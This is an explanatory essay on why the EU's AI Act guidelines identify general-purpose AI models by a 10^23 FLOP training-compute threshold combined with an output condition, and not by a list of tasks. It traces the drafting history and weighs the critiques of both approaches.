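# Why the EU identifies general-purpose AI by a training-compute threshold and not by a list of tasks

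## What the AI Act says a general-purpose AI model is, and where the compute number comes in

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it regulates AI by its use. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, falls under strict rules because of what employers do with it. Chapter V instead covers "general-purpose AI models", the large models underneath products such as ChatGPT. Developers of these models cannot know in advance everything their customers will use them for. Applying the chapter requires knowing which models it covers.

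The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model, without giving a number, as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces Chapter V of the Act, supplemented this definition with a compute threshold. A model would generally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it could generate language, or images or video from text. Counting arithmetic operations seems an odd way to measure versatility, and the Commission could instead have published a list of tasks or tested models' abilities.

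### Models and systems

*Recital 97*, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, distinguishes models from AI systems. A model becomes a system only once someone adds other components, such as a user interface. For example, the trained network that predicts the next word is a model, and the chat website around it, with its text box, accounts and filters, is a system. AI agents are programs that act on their surroundings, for example by calling other software. In its online answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission says that agents typically contain at least one general-purpose model and are systems because they usually have some kind of interface.

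The distinction determines who has which duties. Chapter V's duties fall on the provider of the model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether for money or free of charge. A company that builds its own model into its own chatbot and releases only the chatbot has still placed the model on the market, so the duties still apply. They do not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

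### The definition, phrase by phrase

The binding definition is point 63 of Article 3, the Act's list of definitions. It begins with "an AI model, including where such an AI model is trained" on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervision, the developer hides part of a text, typically the next word, and the model learns to predict it, so nobody has to label the data by hand. The word "including" makes this kind of training an example, not a requirement, so a model trained in another way can also qualify. Recital 97 also mentions unsupervised learning and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward).

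The core of the definition is that the model must show "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Recital 97 calls these two properties the "key functional characteristics" of a general-purpose model. They concern what the model can do, not how large it is or how its provider advertises it. On a plain reading of "capable", a model sold only for answering customer emails still qualifies if it can also translate, summarise and write code.

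Article 3 contains seventy definitions, including one for "floating-point operation", but none for generality, task or competence. The Act therefore leaves unclear whether translating from French and translating from German are different tasks, how many tasks make a wide range, and how well the model must do them. The closest it comes to a standard is its definition of an AI system's "performance" as the ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is little help for a model whose developer had no particular purpose in mind. The European Commission conceded in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) (hereafter the Guidelines) that the definition names relevant factors "in a general manner" but offers no specific criteria that a would-be provider could check.

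The remaining phrases set the definition's limits. A model counts "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and recital 97 lists ways of doing so, including through a software library, an application programming interface (a connection through which other programs send the model requests), a direct download or a physical copy. Others must be able to integrate the model into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". The definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recital 97 confines this exclusion to models used solely for such work, and the exclusion ends when the model is placed on the market.

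Two further recitals make the definition more concrete. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but do not themselves impose obligations. *Recital 98* says that generality "could, inter alia, also be determined by a number of parameters", which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Under the recital, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should be considered general. This criterion combines size with data, though it gives no figure for the data, and it does not settle whether smaller models are general. "Inter alia" (among other things) leaves room for other measures, but the recital does not mention training compute.

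*Recital 99* gives large generative models as "a typical example" of a general-purpose model, because they can flexibly produce content (text, audio, images or video) that suits many different tasks. The example does not set the limits of the category, and the recital contains no number.

### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

Recital 98 refers to the size of the model and the amount of data it is trained on, and training compute combines the two. Developers count text data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model processes the tokens and predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. All of this is arithmetic on floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. One such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP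 used to train it. Chip makers quote a similar-looking figure, FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip calculates and not how many calculations it has done.

For many language models the Guidelines give a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula multiplies by six because each parameter is used in roughly two operations per token to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate the correction.

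Training a model with 2 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^9) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is just above the Commission's threshold of 10^23. Training a model of the same size on 1 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the threshold. The Guidelines give the example of an image-generating model with a billion parameters that took 200,000 hours of processor time to train, which comes to about 10^23 FLOP. A thousand such processors running in parallel would need a little over eight days.

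### The Commission's criterion and its legal weight

The criterion in the Guidelines sets two conditions, and a model must meet both. Its training compute must be greater than 10^23 FLOP. It must also be able to generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text. "Text" includes computer code and "audio" includes speech. Summaries often omit the second condition, but it excludes some models that exceed the compute threshold. A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, fails the criterion because it generates none of these outputs. The compute threshold derives from recital 98 and the list of outputs from recital 99.

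The Commission calls the criterion "indicative". Meeting it suggests that a model is general-purpose but does not settle the question, and the Guidelines allow exceptions both for models that meet it and for models that don't.

The AI Act does not use a compute threshold to define a general-purpose model, though it is often said to count every model above 10^23 FLOP as one. A model's legal status depends on the wording of Article 3(63). The 10^23 figure comes from the Guidelines, which the Commission issued under its Article 96 duty to explain how the Act works in practice. The Guidelines do not bind providers or the courts, and the Commission itself acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can also amend or withdraw the figure without going back to the Parliament and the member states, which it could not do with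 the definition.

Providers still can't ignore the number. The Commission has exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, and it has announced that it will base enforcement on the Guidelines while assessing each case individually. A provider who disagrees has to persuade the Commission or, failing that, the Court.

The Act itself contains a different compute figure, 10^25 FLOP, which is a hundred times higher. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. This threshold is legally binding, but it applies only to models that already qualify as general-purpose.

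### What classification triggers

Article 53 gives the provider of a general-purpose model four duties. The provider must keep up-to-date technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also give documentation to companies that want to build on the model, so that they can understand its capabilities, use it properly and meet their own obligations. It must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders who have formally opted their works out of text and data mining. Finally, it must publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

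These duties are mostly about documentation and disclosure. If the criterion covers a provider by mistake, that provider faces paperwork rather than a ban, which matters when judging how precise the criterion needs to be.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties and from the duty to appoint a representative. The exemption applies if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider publishes the parameters along with information on the model's architecture and how to use it. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary, because a model's parameters reveal little about the data used to train it. The Commission reads the conditions for the exemption strictly. A model does not qualify if its licence restricts it to research or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain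 number of users, or if its provider charges for access. No open-source exemption applies to models with systemic risk.

Compute also matters when one company modifies another's model. Under the Commission's indicative test, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, though its duties cover only the modification. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk.

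### The law in December 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and came into force on 27 July 2026. It is best known for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it left the articles on general-purpose models' obligations, the systemic-risk threshold and fines unchanged, along with their dates. In Article 3, it rewrote the definition of "safety component" and added definitions of two company sizes, but did not change the wording of point 63.

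The Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group develops both the model and the system. Whether a model counts as general-purpose can therefore now determine which authority supervises the products built on it.

The criterion has not changed either. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a survey of the law that covers the Omnibus, lists the July 2025 Guidelines and no later revision.

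The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the date the Act had always set. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order measures up to and including a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

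## The case for listing functions or tasks, and why negotiators dropped it

Article 3(63) of the AI Act gives no examples of "tasks", though earlier drafts did. From November 2021 until the last weeks of negotiation in 2023, the member states' governments described general-purpose AI by naming functions it performs, such as speech recognition, question answering and translation. Such a list has considerable merits, and its failure partly explains why the Commission later turned to a training-compute threshold.

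### How the list came and went

The Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, then each amend the proposal before negotiating a common text. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no provisions on general-purpose AI. It sorted AI systems largely by their "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) points out that this approach already didn't fit the technology. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, in June 2020.

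The country holding the Council's six-month presidency drafts the compromises, and Slovenia drafted the first. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November, treated general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, so selling one did not in itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. The list of functions began in a recital describing the systems the Act would leave alone. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the recital's description of systems "able to perform generally applicable functions", with speech recognition, question answering and translation among the examples and an "etc." at the end.

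Under the French presidency, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), dated 13 May, moved the list of functions from the recital into the definition and reversed its effect by bringing the systems under the Act. If others might use a general-purpose system as a high-risk system, or as part of one, its provider would have to meet many of the high-risk requirements. Providers could avoid this by ruling out high-risk uses in their instructions in good faith, and the draft exempted small and medium-sized companies altogether. In a change that later mattered, the draft also required that the provider intend the system to perform the functions, whereas previously the system only had to be "able" to perform them.

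The Czech presidency kept this definition almost unchanged in the Council of the EU's negotiating position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The definition covers any AI system "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions" and gives seven examples: recognising images, recognising speech, generating audio, generating video, detecting patterns, answering questions and translating. The list ends with "and others". The member states' ambassadors approved the text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers adopted it on 6 December.

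In June 2023 Parliament adopted a different position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. It put new duties on providers of "foundation models", a term Stanford researchers had coined in 2021. Parliament defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. This definition lists no functions. It also shifted the focus from finished systems to the models inside them and, unlike the Council's, included the scale of training.

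The phrase about distinct tasks had been in use for some time. Mozilla (2022) compared the Council's list with a rival definition from researchers at University College London and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Their definition covered systems that can accomplish or adapt to "a range of distinct tasks", including some they were not specifically trained for.

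Negotiators had dropped the list of functions by 6 December 2023, two days before they reached a political deal. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) contains almost the same definition as the Act, including "significant generality" and a "wide range of distinct tasks". The exclusion for research and prototyping was added later. The draft also contains an early version of recital 98, with its reference to a billion parameters and a sentence saying that the Commission should have the power to update "the technical elements of the definition". The final recital omits that sentence. The draft's rules on technical documentation require providers to describe the tasks they intend the model to perform, but this description doesn't affect whether the model is general-purpose.

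The compromise document does not explain why negotiators dropped the functions. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call the final definition "rather general" and suggest that negotiators may have chosen it for its flexibility. This is an outside interpretation, but a plausible one. General-purpose AI was among the most disputed subjects of the negotiations, which ended with a 36-hour session, and several large member states, including France and Germany, had resisted Parliament's approach. Negotiators probably found an open-ended phrase easier to agree on than a list of functions. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and the Council in May, without settling what "task" meant.

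### The case for a list

The Act defines general-purpose models by the tasks they can perform, so the most literal way to apply it is to list some tasks and test how many a model can do. This measures the property named in the law, whereas anyone who uses training compute has to show that compute tracks generality.

Outsiders can also check a model against a list of tasks. A customer, journalist or rival company can test a chatbot on translation, summarising and programming in an afternoon. They cannot observe how many operations went into training it, and developers often do not disclose that figure. If a provider and a regulator disagree about whether a model can translate, they can settle the dispute in court by testing it on a text.

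The strongest argument for a list is probably that it doesn't depend on how a model was developed. Suppose two models can do the same forty things, but one developer used 10^24 FLOP and the other, with better data and a cleverer method, used 10^22. A list puts both models in the same class, whereas the Commission's criterion covers only the first. A list of varied tasks would also exclude the weather model from the previous section without a second condition about outputs, because that model only forecasts the weather.

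Even the Council's reliance on the provider's intention had an advantage. Developers know what they intend to sell before they start training, so a start-up could have compared the definition with its business plan and had some idea of whether it applied. Finding out what a model can do takes longer and can't begin until the model exists.

### Turning the list into a test

The Council named functions but did not say how many a system had to perform, or how well. In April 2022, Nicolas Moës suggested two ways to close this gap in a paper for The Future Society, a think tank. He preferred to classify a system as general-purpose if it scored above an unspecified percentage on an EU testing suite for generality, run by a European Benchmarking Institute. As a temporary solution, he proposed that a system would qualify if one could reasonably foresee it carrying out, "without substantial modification",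 a broad range of tasks from an official EU list, for example at least ten.

The count clearly improves on the Council's text because it sets a number, which a system that only recognises speech would presumably not reach. Because of the words "reasonably foreseen", regulators would also not have to test every system on every task. But neither the institute nor the list existed, and Moës himself ranked the list second.

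In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023), Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, two of whom worked at the Future of Life Institute and one at Stanford, compared seven definitions, including the Council's and both of Moës's. They concluded that all seven depended on some notion of distinct tasks, whether the text called them tasks, functions or purposes. They then asked whether each of four ways of judging a system against that notion was practical, flexible across different kinds of AI, and likely to remain usable as the technology changed.

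*Quantity*, the measure Moës uses, is the number of distinct tasks a system can in principle perform. This measure is weak because it includes tasks the system would perform badly. A crude autocomplete program could in principle write the rest of a complex report, since it can always suggest another word, but the result would not be worth reading.

*Performance* deals with this by measuring how well the system does each task, usually with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Someone has to choose the benchmarks and set a pass mark for each task, and developers who want to avoid regulation have a reason to make their systems look worse than they are.

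*Adaptability* is how easily a system learns a new task, for instance from a few examples in the user's request. A large language model can pick up a task from a description, while a face recognition system is useless without a picture of a face. Uuk and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Its makers had customised the model for one purpose, but players who typed the right prompts could get it to do the other things GPT-3 could do. The example also counts against the Council's wording, because the provider's intention was a poor guide to what the product could do.

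*Emergence* refers to abilities that appear as developers scale up a model, even though nobody specifically trained it for them. Uuk and colleagues cite research in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP may manage tasks that a model trained with 10^20 cannot. Compute enters their analysis here as a cause of generality, not as a way to measure it. They regard observed emergence as a good sign that a system is general-purpose, but they would not rule a system out for lack of it, since users may discover an ability only long after release.

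They recommended setting a threshold for each of the four approaches and classifying a system as general-purpose if it passed any one threshold, but they did not propose values. This rule makes evasion harder, because a provider has to stay below all four thresholds. It also combines the false positives of all four, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's warning against including narrow systems.

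### Who would have been covered

Uuk and colleagues thought the Council's definition was so broad that it might cover linear regression, the method of fitting the best straight line to a set of points. Boine and Rolnick describe a teacher who plots the heights and weights of twenty pupils, draws such a line and uses it to guess the weight of a twenty-first. The teacher could do this by hand, but it is still a way of detecting a pattern. The definition lists "pattern detection" as a function, and people use regression in almost every field.

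This example is somewhat unfair to the Council. A general-purpose system had to be an AI system, and the Council had narrowed that term to systems with "elements of autonomy" that use machine learning or logic-based methods. It had removed statistical approaches, which the Commission's 2021 proposal expressly included. Whether a regression would still have qualified is unclear, because the line between statistics and machine learning is blurry.

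Speech recognition is a harder case to explain away. A program that only turns speech into text is plainly an AI system, and its provider plainly intends it to perform one of the functions on the list. The definition did not require a second function. It added that a general-purpose system "may be used in a plurality of contexts", but a dictation program can serve doctors, lawyers and journalists. So the Council's text covered software that does one thing in many places. Most people would call such software widely useful but not general, and a definition of general-purpose AI needs to distinguish the two. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, criticized the official wording for making it difficult to tell general-purpose systems from others.

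The *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) gives some evidence of how companies understood the definition. A group of European AI associations questioned 113 start-ups in six countries between mid-October and mid-November 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Of the 112 that answered the question, 45% considered their own system general-purpose. Uuk and colleagues report that a further 13% were not sure, so only about two in five thought they were outside the definition. The survey notes that the rules were aimed at large models from big technology companies, but that many European start-ups fell within their scope too.

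The survey can't establish that the definition covered 45% of start-ups. The start-ups classified themselves, about a third of them had not looked into the Act before the survey, and the associations that ran it were openly campaigning against the draft. Some founders may also have chosen the "general purpose" label because it sounded flattering. Companies within the definition would not necessarily have had to comply either, at least under the French draft, which exempted smaller companies from the duties. But the survey does suggest that companies found it hard to rule themselves out, which is a problem for a legal definition even if they misread it.

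Large businesses had a different complaint. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, argued that regulating general-purpose AI broadly "defies the logic of the risk-based approach", which imposes duties on dangerous uses. This objection applies to any rule that covers models because they are general, so a better list would not have answered it.

### What counts as one task

Adding a minimum number of tasks, as Moës did, would exclude the dictation program. But whether a program meets the minimum depends on how broadly a task is defined. The EU has 24 official languages, which make 552 combinations of a source and a target language. A program that only translates between these languages would meet a ten-task minimum if each combination counted as a task, but not if translation counted as one task, as it does on the Council's list.

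Uuk and colleagues looked for existing lists that the EU might adopt, and these differ in the same way. O*NET, an American database of occupations, contains 19,500 task statements describing what people do at work and a coarser list of 300 "intermediate work activities", such as analysing data or coaching others. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks, including finding the legal moves in a chess position and evaluating a random logical expression. The table applies Moës's figure of ten to each list, then shows how many entries would be the same share of that list as ten of the 300 activities.

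| List | Entries | Ten tasks as a share of the list | Entries equal in share to 10 of 300 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| O*NET task statements | 19,500 | 0.05% | 650 |
| O*NET intermediate work activities | 300 | 3.3% | 10 |
| BIG-bench tasks | 213 | 4.7% | about 7 |

On average there are 65 task statements for every intermediate activity. A model could therefore perform ten tasks from the long list that all fall under one activity on the short list, while ten activities correspond to roughly 650 task statements. If legislators had written "ten tasks" into the law and let a standards body choose the list, the standards body would have decided which models the law covers.

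Using a percentage instead of a count doesn't help much, because the lists also differ in what they leave out. BIG-bench is a test for language models, so even a versatile image generator would do badly on it. O*NET describes human jobs, many of which involve physical work. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford, sorts AI tasks into broad fields such as language, speech and computer vision. A text-only chatbot covers one of these fields, however many text tasks it can do.

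Entries can also overlap. Uuk and colleagues found that O*NET treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks, so a model that writes policy memos would score twice. Merging such pairs across 19,500 entries would take a lot of editing, and each merger would move some model closer to the threshold or further from it, so providers would have a commercial interest in every decision.

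The list would also need constant updating. New products create new tasks, and Uuk and colleagues expected the EU to need specialised staff to identify and map them. They suggested giving this work to benchmarking authorities and to experts on the AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act. An outdated list would matter less for the largest models, which would pass almost any list, than for models near the threshold, where one or two missing tasks could decide whether a model counted as general-purpose.

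Providers near the threshold would also have a reason to game the count. A provider whose model performs eleven listed tasks could make it refuse two of them and fall to nine. Under Moës's wording this might not work, because a customer who could easily remove the refusals would still have an eleven-task model "without substantial modification". But the regulator would then have to argue about what counts as substantial. Uuk and colleagues worried about this too, and noted that developers could deliberately fall short on either a task count or a standardised test. Any threshold gives providers a reason to stay just below it, but a task count is unusually easy to lower, since a provider can block a marginal task with little loss and leave the rest of the product unchanged.

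The EU could still have chosen a list, set a level of detail, written a pass mark for each entry and paid staff to maintain it. But the list would then have lost most of the simplicity that made it attractive, and it would have looked much like the testing suite Moës had wanted in the first place.

### Why a list works for high-risk uses

The AI Act does rely on a list in Annex III, which names the uses that make an AI system high-risk, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. Lawmakers wrote, negotiated and revised this list in the same negotiations in which they dropped the list of functions. In its December 2022 position, the Council of the EU removed three uses, including the detection of deep fakes by police, and added two, one of them life and health insurance. It also let the Commission delete uses as well as add them. The Slovenian draft had required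 the Commission to consider every two years whether the list needed changing.

Annex III has also led to disputes about what its entries cover, though lawyers are used to settling disputes of that kind. BusinessEurope complained that the annex was too open to interpretation. In the start-up survey, at least a third of companies thought their system might be high-risk, while the Commission had assumed 5–15%. The Council added a filter for systems whose output plays only a minor part in a decision.

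Uses suit a list because the provider chooses them and writes them down. If a company sells software for ranking job applicants, its brochure is evidence of the intended purpose. One match is enough to make the system a candidate for the high-risk rules, so nobody has to count matches or make categories such as "recruitment" and "credit" equally broad. The list also does not have to be complete. Lawmakers include only the uses that worry them, and if they forget one, the other entries still apply.

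A list of tasks for identifying general-purpose AI would serve as a sample of everything a model might do, including things its developer had not thought of. The individual tasks would hardly matter, and no one drafting Chapter V was worried about translation as such. Whether a model counted as general-purpose would depend on how well the sample had been chosen. A model can also have abilities that its developer does not advertise, as players of AI Dungeon found.

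The open definition that replaced the list has not removed the uncertainty. The Law Society of Ireland's *Lack of AI definition gives lawmakers difficult task* raises the questions of whether it covers too much and whether some systems may still fall outside it. When the Commission had to answer such questions for providers in 2025, it considered drawing up a precise list of tasks but concluded that this was not feasible.

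## The Commission's case for one number that providers can estimate

Having ruled out a precise list of tasks, the Commission needed another way for companies to find out whether the rules covered their models. The European Commission explains in paragraphs 13 to 19 of the Guidelines why it settled on training compute. Its reasoning comes down to six premises and a conclusion:

1. Article 3(63) names the factors that make a model general-purpose but gives would-be providers nothing specific to check.
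2. Many companies and other bodies, some of them small, have to work out whether they are providers, so the conditions should be simple to check.
3. General-purpose models have such varied capabilities and uses that a precise list of required tasks is not feasible.
4. Recitals 98 and 99 already point to a model's size, the amount of its training data and its ability to generate content.
5. Training compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily.
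6. Models that generate language can usually do a wider range of tasks than other models, and models that turn text into images or video are also flexible enough to include.
7. A compute threshold combined with a condition about outputs is therefore the most suitable criterion "at present".

The Commission argues that training compute is better than the available alternatives, not that it is accurate in every case. It calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and promises to keep looking for other criteria that smaller companies could apply with relative ease. To refute the argument, a critic therefore has to name a criterion that classifies models better and that a small company could still check easily. Finding a model that the threshold misclassifies is not enough.

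### What the April 2025 draft said more openly

The Guidelines say little about the criteria the Commission rejected. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the draft it released for comment on 22 April 2025, is more explicit. It says benchmarks might help to classify a model in some cases but are "still too immature to form the basis of reliable criteria". It also describes compute as an imperfect proxy that is "currently the best metric for legal certainty".

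Legal certainty is the principle that people should be able to work out in advance what the law requires of them. A rule can provide this certainty even if it is a poor measure of the quality it stands for. A minimum voting age, for example, is a poor measure of political maturity, but everyone knows when they may first vote. On this reading, the AI Office chose compute mainly because providers can tell whether their models meet the threshold, and only secondarily because compute tracks generality.

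The July text contains neither statement. The European Commission replaced the remark about immature benchmarks with a footnote saying that it may take benchmarks into account in future, and it no longer mentions legal certainty when it defends compute. It also changed the legal form of the test. Under the April text, a model above the threshold was presumed to be general-purpose unless there was evidence to the contrary. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, notes that the final text no longer mentions presumptions here and instead uses the phrase "an indicative criterion". The practical difference may be small, since both versions allow exceptions. But a provider can rely less on an indication than on a presumption, so the Commission gave up a little of the certainty that had been its best reason for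 using a number.

### Why compute and not something else

The problems with task lists do not by themselves justify a compute threshold, because the Commission could also have used a parameter count, separate thresholds for parameters and data, a set of benchmarks or a case-by-case assessment. The Guidelines also reject only one kind of list, a precise list of tasks that a model *must* be able to perform. Paragraph 14 does not address the proposal by Moës, under which a model would have qualified by performing any ten tasks from an official list.

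The requirement that the check be simple rules out more of the options. Case-by-case assessment doesn't meet it, because a company learns whether its model counts as general-purpose only after a regulator has examined it. Benchmarks meet it only if someone first chooses the tests and sets the pass marks. A parameter count meets it easily, and on simplicity alone is better than compute, because every developer knows how many parameters its model has.

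Recital 98 weighs against using a parameter count alone, because it also requires a large amount of data, without specifying how much. A compute threshold supplies that figure indirectly. This is the strongest part of the Commission's argument, because it ties the choice of metric to something the legislators wrote.

Recital 98, however, supports only the classification of large models as general-purpose and leaves the status of smaller models open. The Guidelines also use the threshold to exclude models. In one of their examples, a language model is trained with 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and the Commission says this indicates that the model "should not be" general-purpose. The Commission could reply that small developers mostly want to know whether they can disregard Chapter V, so a criterion that could only include models would be useless to them. That is a good practical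 reason, but it comes from the wish for a simple check rather than from the recital.

### Turning two numbers into one

The European Commission presents the merging of parameters and data as an advantage, because it needs only one threshold instead of two. The price is that very different models get the same score. By the approximation given earlier (six times parameters times tokens), each of these hypothetical models would take about 1.02 × 10^23 FLOP to train, just over the line:

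| Parameters | Training tokens | Meets recital 98's parameter figure? |
|---:|---:|---|
| 500 million | 34 trillion | No |
| 1 billion | 17 trillion | Yes |
| 100 billion | 170 billion | Yes |

The smallest of them meets the compute threshold with half the parameters that recital 98 mentions. A model with a billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, a large amount of text by most standards, falls below the threshold at 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

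A provider who uses this formula has to know both numbers before multiplying them, so two separate thresholds would have been no harder to check. Merging the numbers saves effort only for a provider who estimates compute from hardware records, as in the Guidelines' example of an image model.

A better defence of the single threshold, which the Commission does not make, is that it is harder to avoid than separate thresholds for parameters and training data. If the law required at least a billion parameters, a company could build a model with 990 million, train it on as much text as it liked and remain outside its scope. If the threshold instead applies to the product of parameters and data, a company gains nothing by cutting parameters and adding data to compensate. Whether it matters that the product hides the two separate figures then depends on whether models with equal compute but different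 proportions of parameters and data differ in generality, which paragraph 16 does not discuss.

Neither number reflects the kind of data a model was trained on. A trillion tokens of chess games count the same as a trillion tokens from the open web, though only the web text would teach a model to write a letter. The EU AI Office conceded this in April, when it said that generality depends on the modality "and other characteristics of the data used for training" as well as on compute. The condition about outputs exists partly to make up for this omission.

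### Why language is singled out

The European Commission argues that models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". Language gives a model this range because a user can describe a new task in a sentence and receive the result as text, whether the task is a translation, a contract summary or a piece of code. Users can't do this with a chess model trained with ten times the threshold compute, and the extra compute only makes it better at chess.

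The case is weaker for models that generate images and video, as the Commission partly admits when it says that they typically have a narrower range of capabilities and uses than language models. It still includes text-to-image and text-to-video models because they can produce a wide range of visual outputs, a reason close to the wording of recital 99. It also applies the same compute threshold to them. If a given amount of compute produces less generality in image models than in language models, one would expect a higher threshold for image models, or at least an explanation of why the threshold is the same.

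The Commission also argues awkwardly, because it says that it could not list the capabilities a model must have and then lists three in its condition about outputs. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German institute that provides information services to researchers, made a related complaint about the April draft. Its *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines* (2025) argues that the draft contradicted itself by declaring task lists impossible and then offering exemptions to models with a narrow field of application, which assumes that someone can define such fields.

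Both objections have partial answers. The Commission's list can be short because each of its three entries is a kind of output that serves many tasks, and a developer can easily tell whether its model produces text. Recognising a clearly narrow model, such as one that only transcribes speech, does not require listing everything else a model might do.

Even so, the list of three has had some of the same problems as the Council's list of functions. In April it included only text and images. One of the AI Office's examples was a model trained only on speech that matched text models on benchmarks. The AI Office had to explain that the presumption missed this model but that the benchmarks showed it to be general-purpose. By July the Commission had added speech. The April draft also suggested that the provider of a model trained only on code could rebut the presumption, because coding is a narrow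 set of tasks. In the July version, "text" includes code and the example is gone. That may be the better choice, because people now do many other tasks by writing programs.

The July criterion covers "text-to-image" models, so a model that increases the resolution of photographs without using text should fail it. In one example, the Guidelines nevertheless say that such a model meets the criterion because it "can generate images", and then exclude it for being narrow. The model is excluded either way, but the example seems to be left over from the April wording.

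### The general case for compute thresholds

The idea of regulating AI by training compute came from outside the Commission. Its fullest defence is Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. The paper gives six advantages: compute correlates with capabilities and therefore with risk, it is easy to measure, it is hard to reduce without making the model worse, developers know it early, outsiders can verify it, and it rises with the cost of training. A shorter version of the list appears in Erben, Negele and colleagues' *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the JRC, the Commission's scientific service. Heim co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent sources.

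Unlike a test of abilities, a compute threshold lets developers know early whether a model will qualify as general-purpose. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan the model's size and the amount of data in advance, and they can estimate the compute from those two figures. Heim and Koessler value this early knowledge because it lets a company take precautions during training, such as protecting the model from theft. The duties for general-purpose models are milder, but early knowledge also helps with the training-data summary, because keeping records while collecting the data is much easier than reconstructing them after a finished model has passed a test.

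In principle, a cloud company can verify how much computing an AI provider used without seeing the model or the data. This helps a regulator with access to the cloud company, but not the provider's customers or rivals. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives authorities the power to demand such data, and they doubted that comprehensive verification was feasible without new legal frameworks or international agreements. They suggested comparing two independent estimates of a provider's compute. They also suggested investigating models that perform unusually well for the amount declared, which would require capability tests.

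Compute seems harder to game than a task count. Heim and Koessler argue that, with a given design and training method, using less compute produces a less capable model, whereas a developer could lower a model's score on a particular benchmark and lose little. To stay below a compute threshold, a developer has to train the model less or find a more efficient method. Heim and Koessler regard efficiency gains as ordinary technical progress, not evasion. That is a fair description of motives, but a more efficient model below the threshold is just as general whatever its developer intended.

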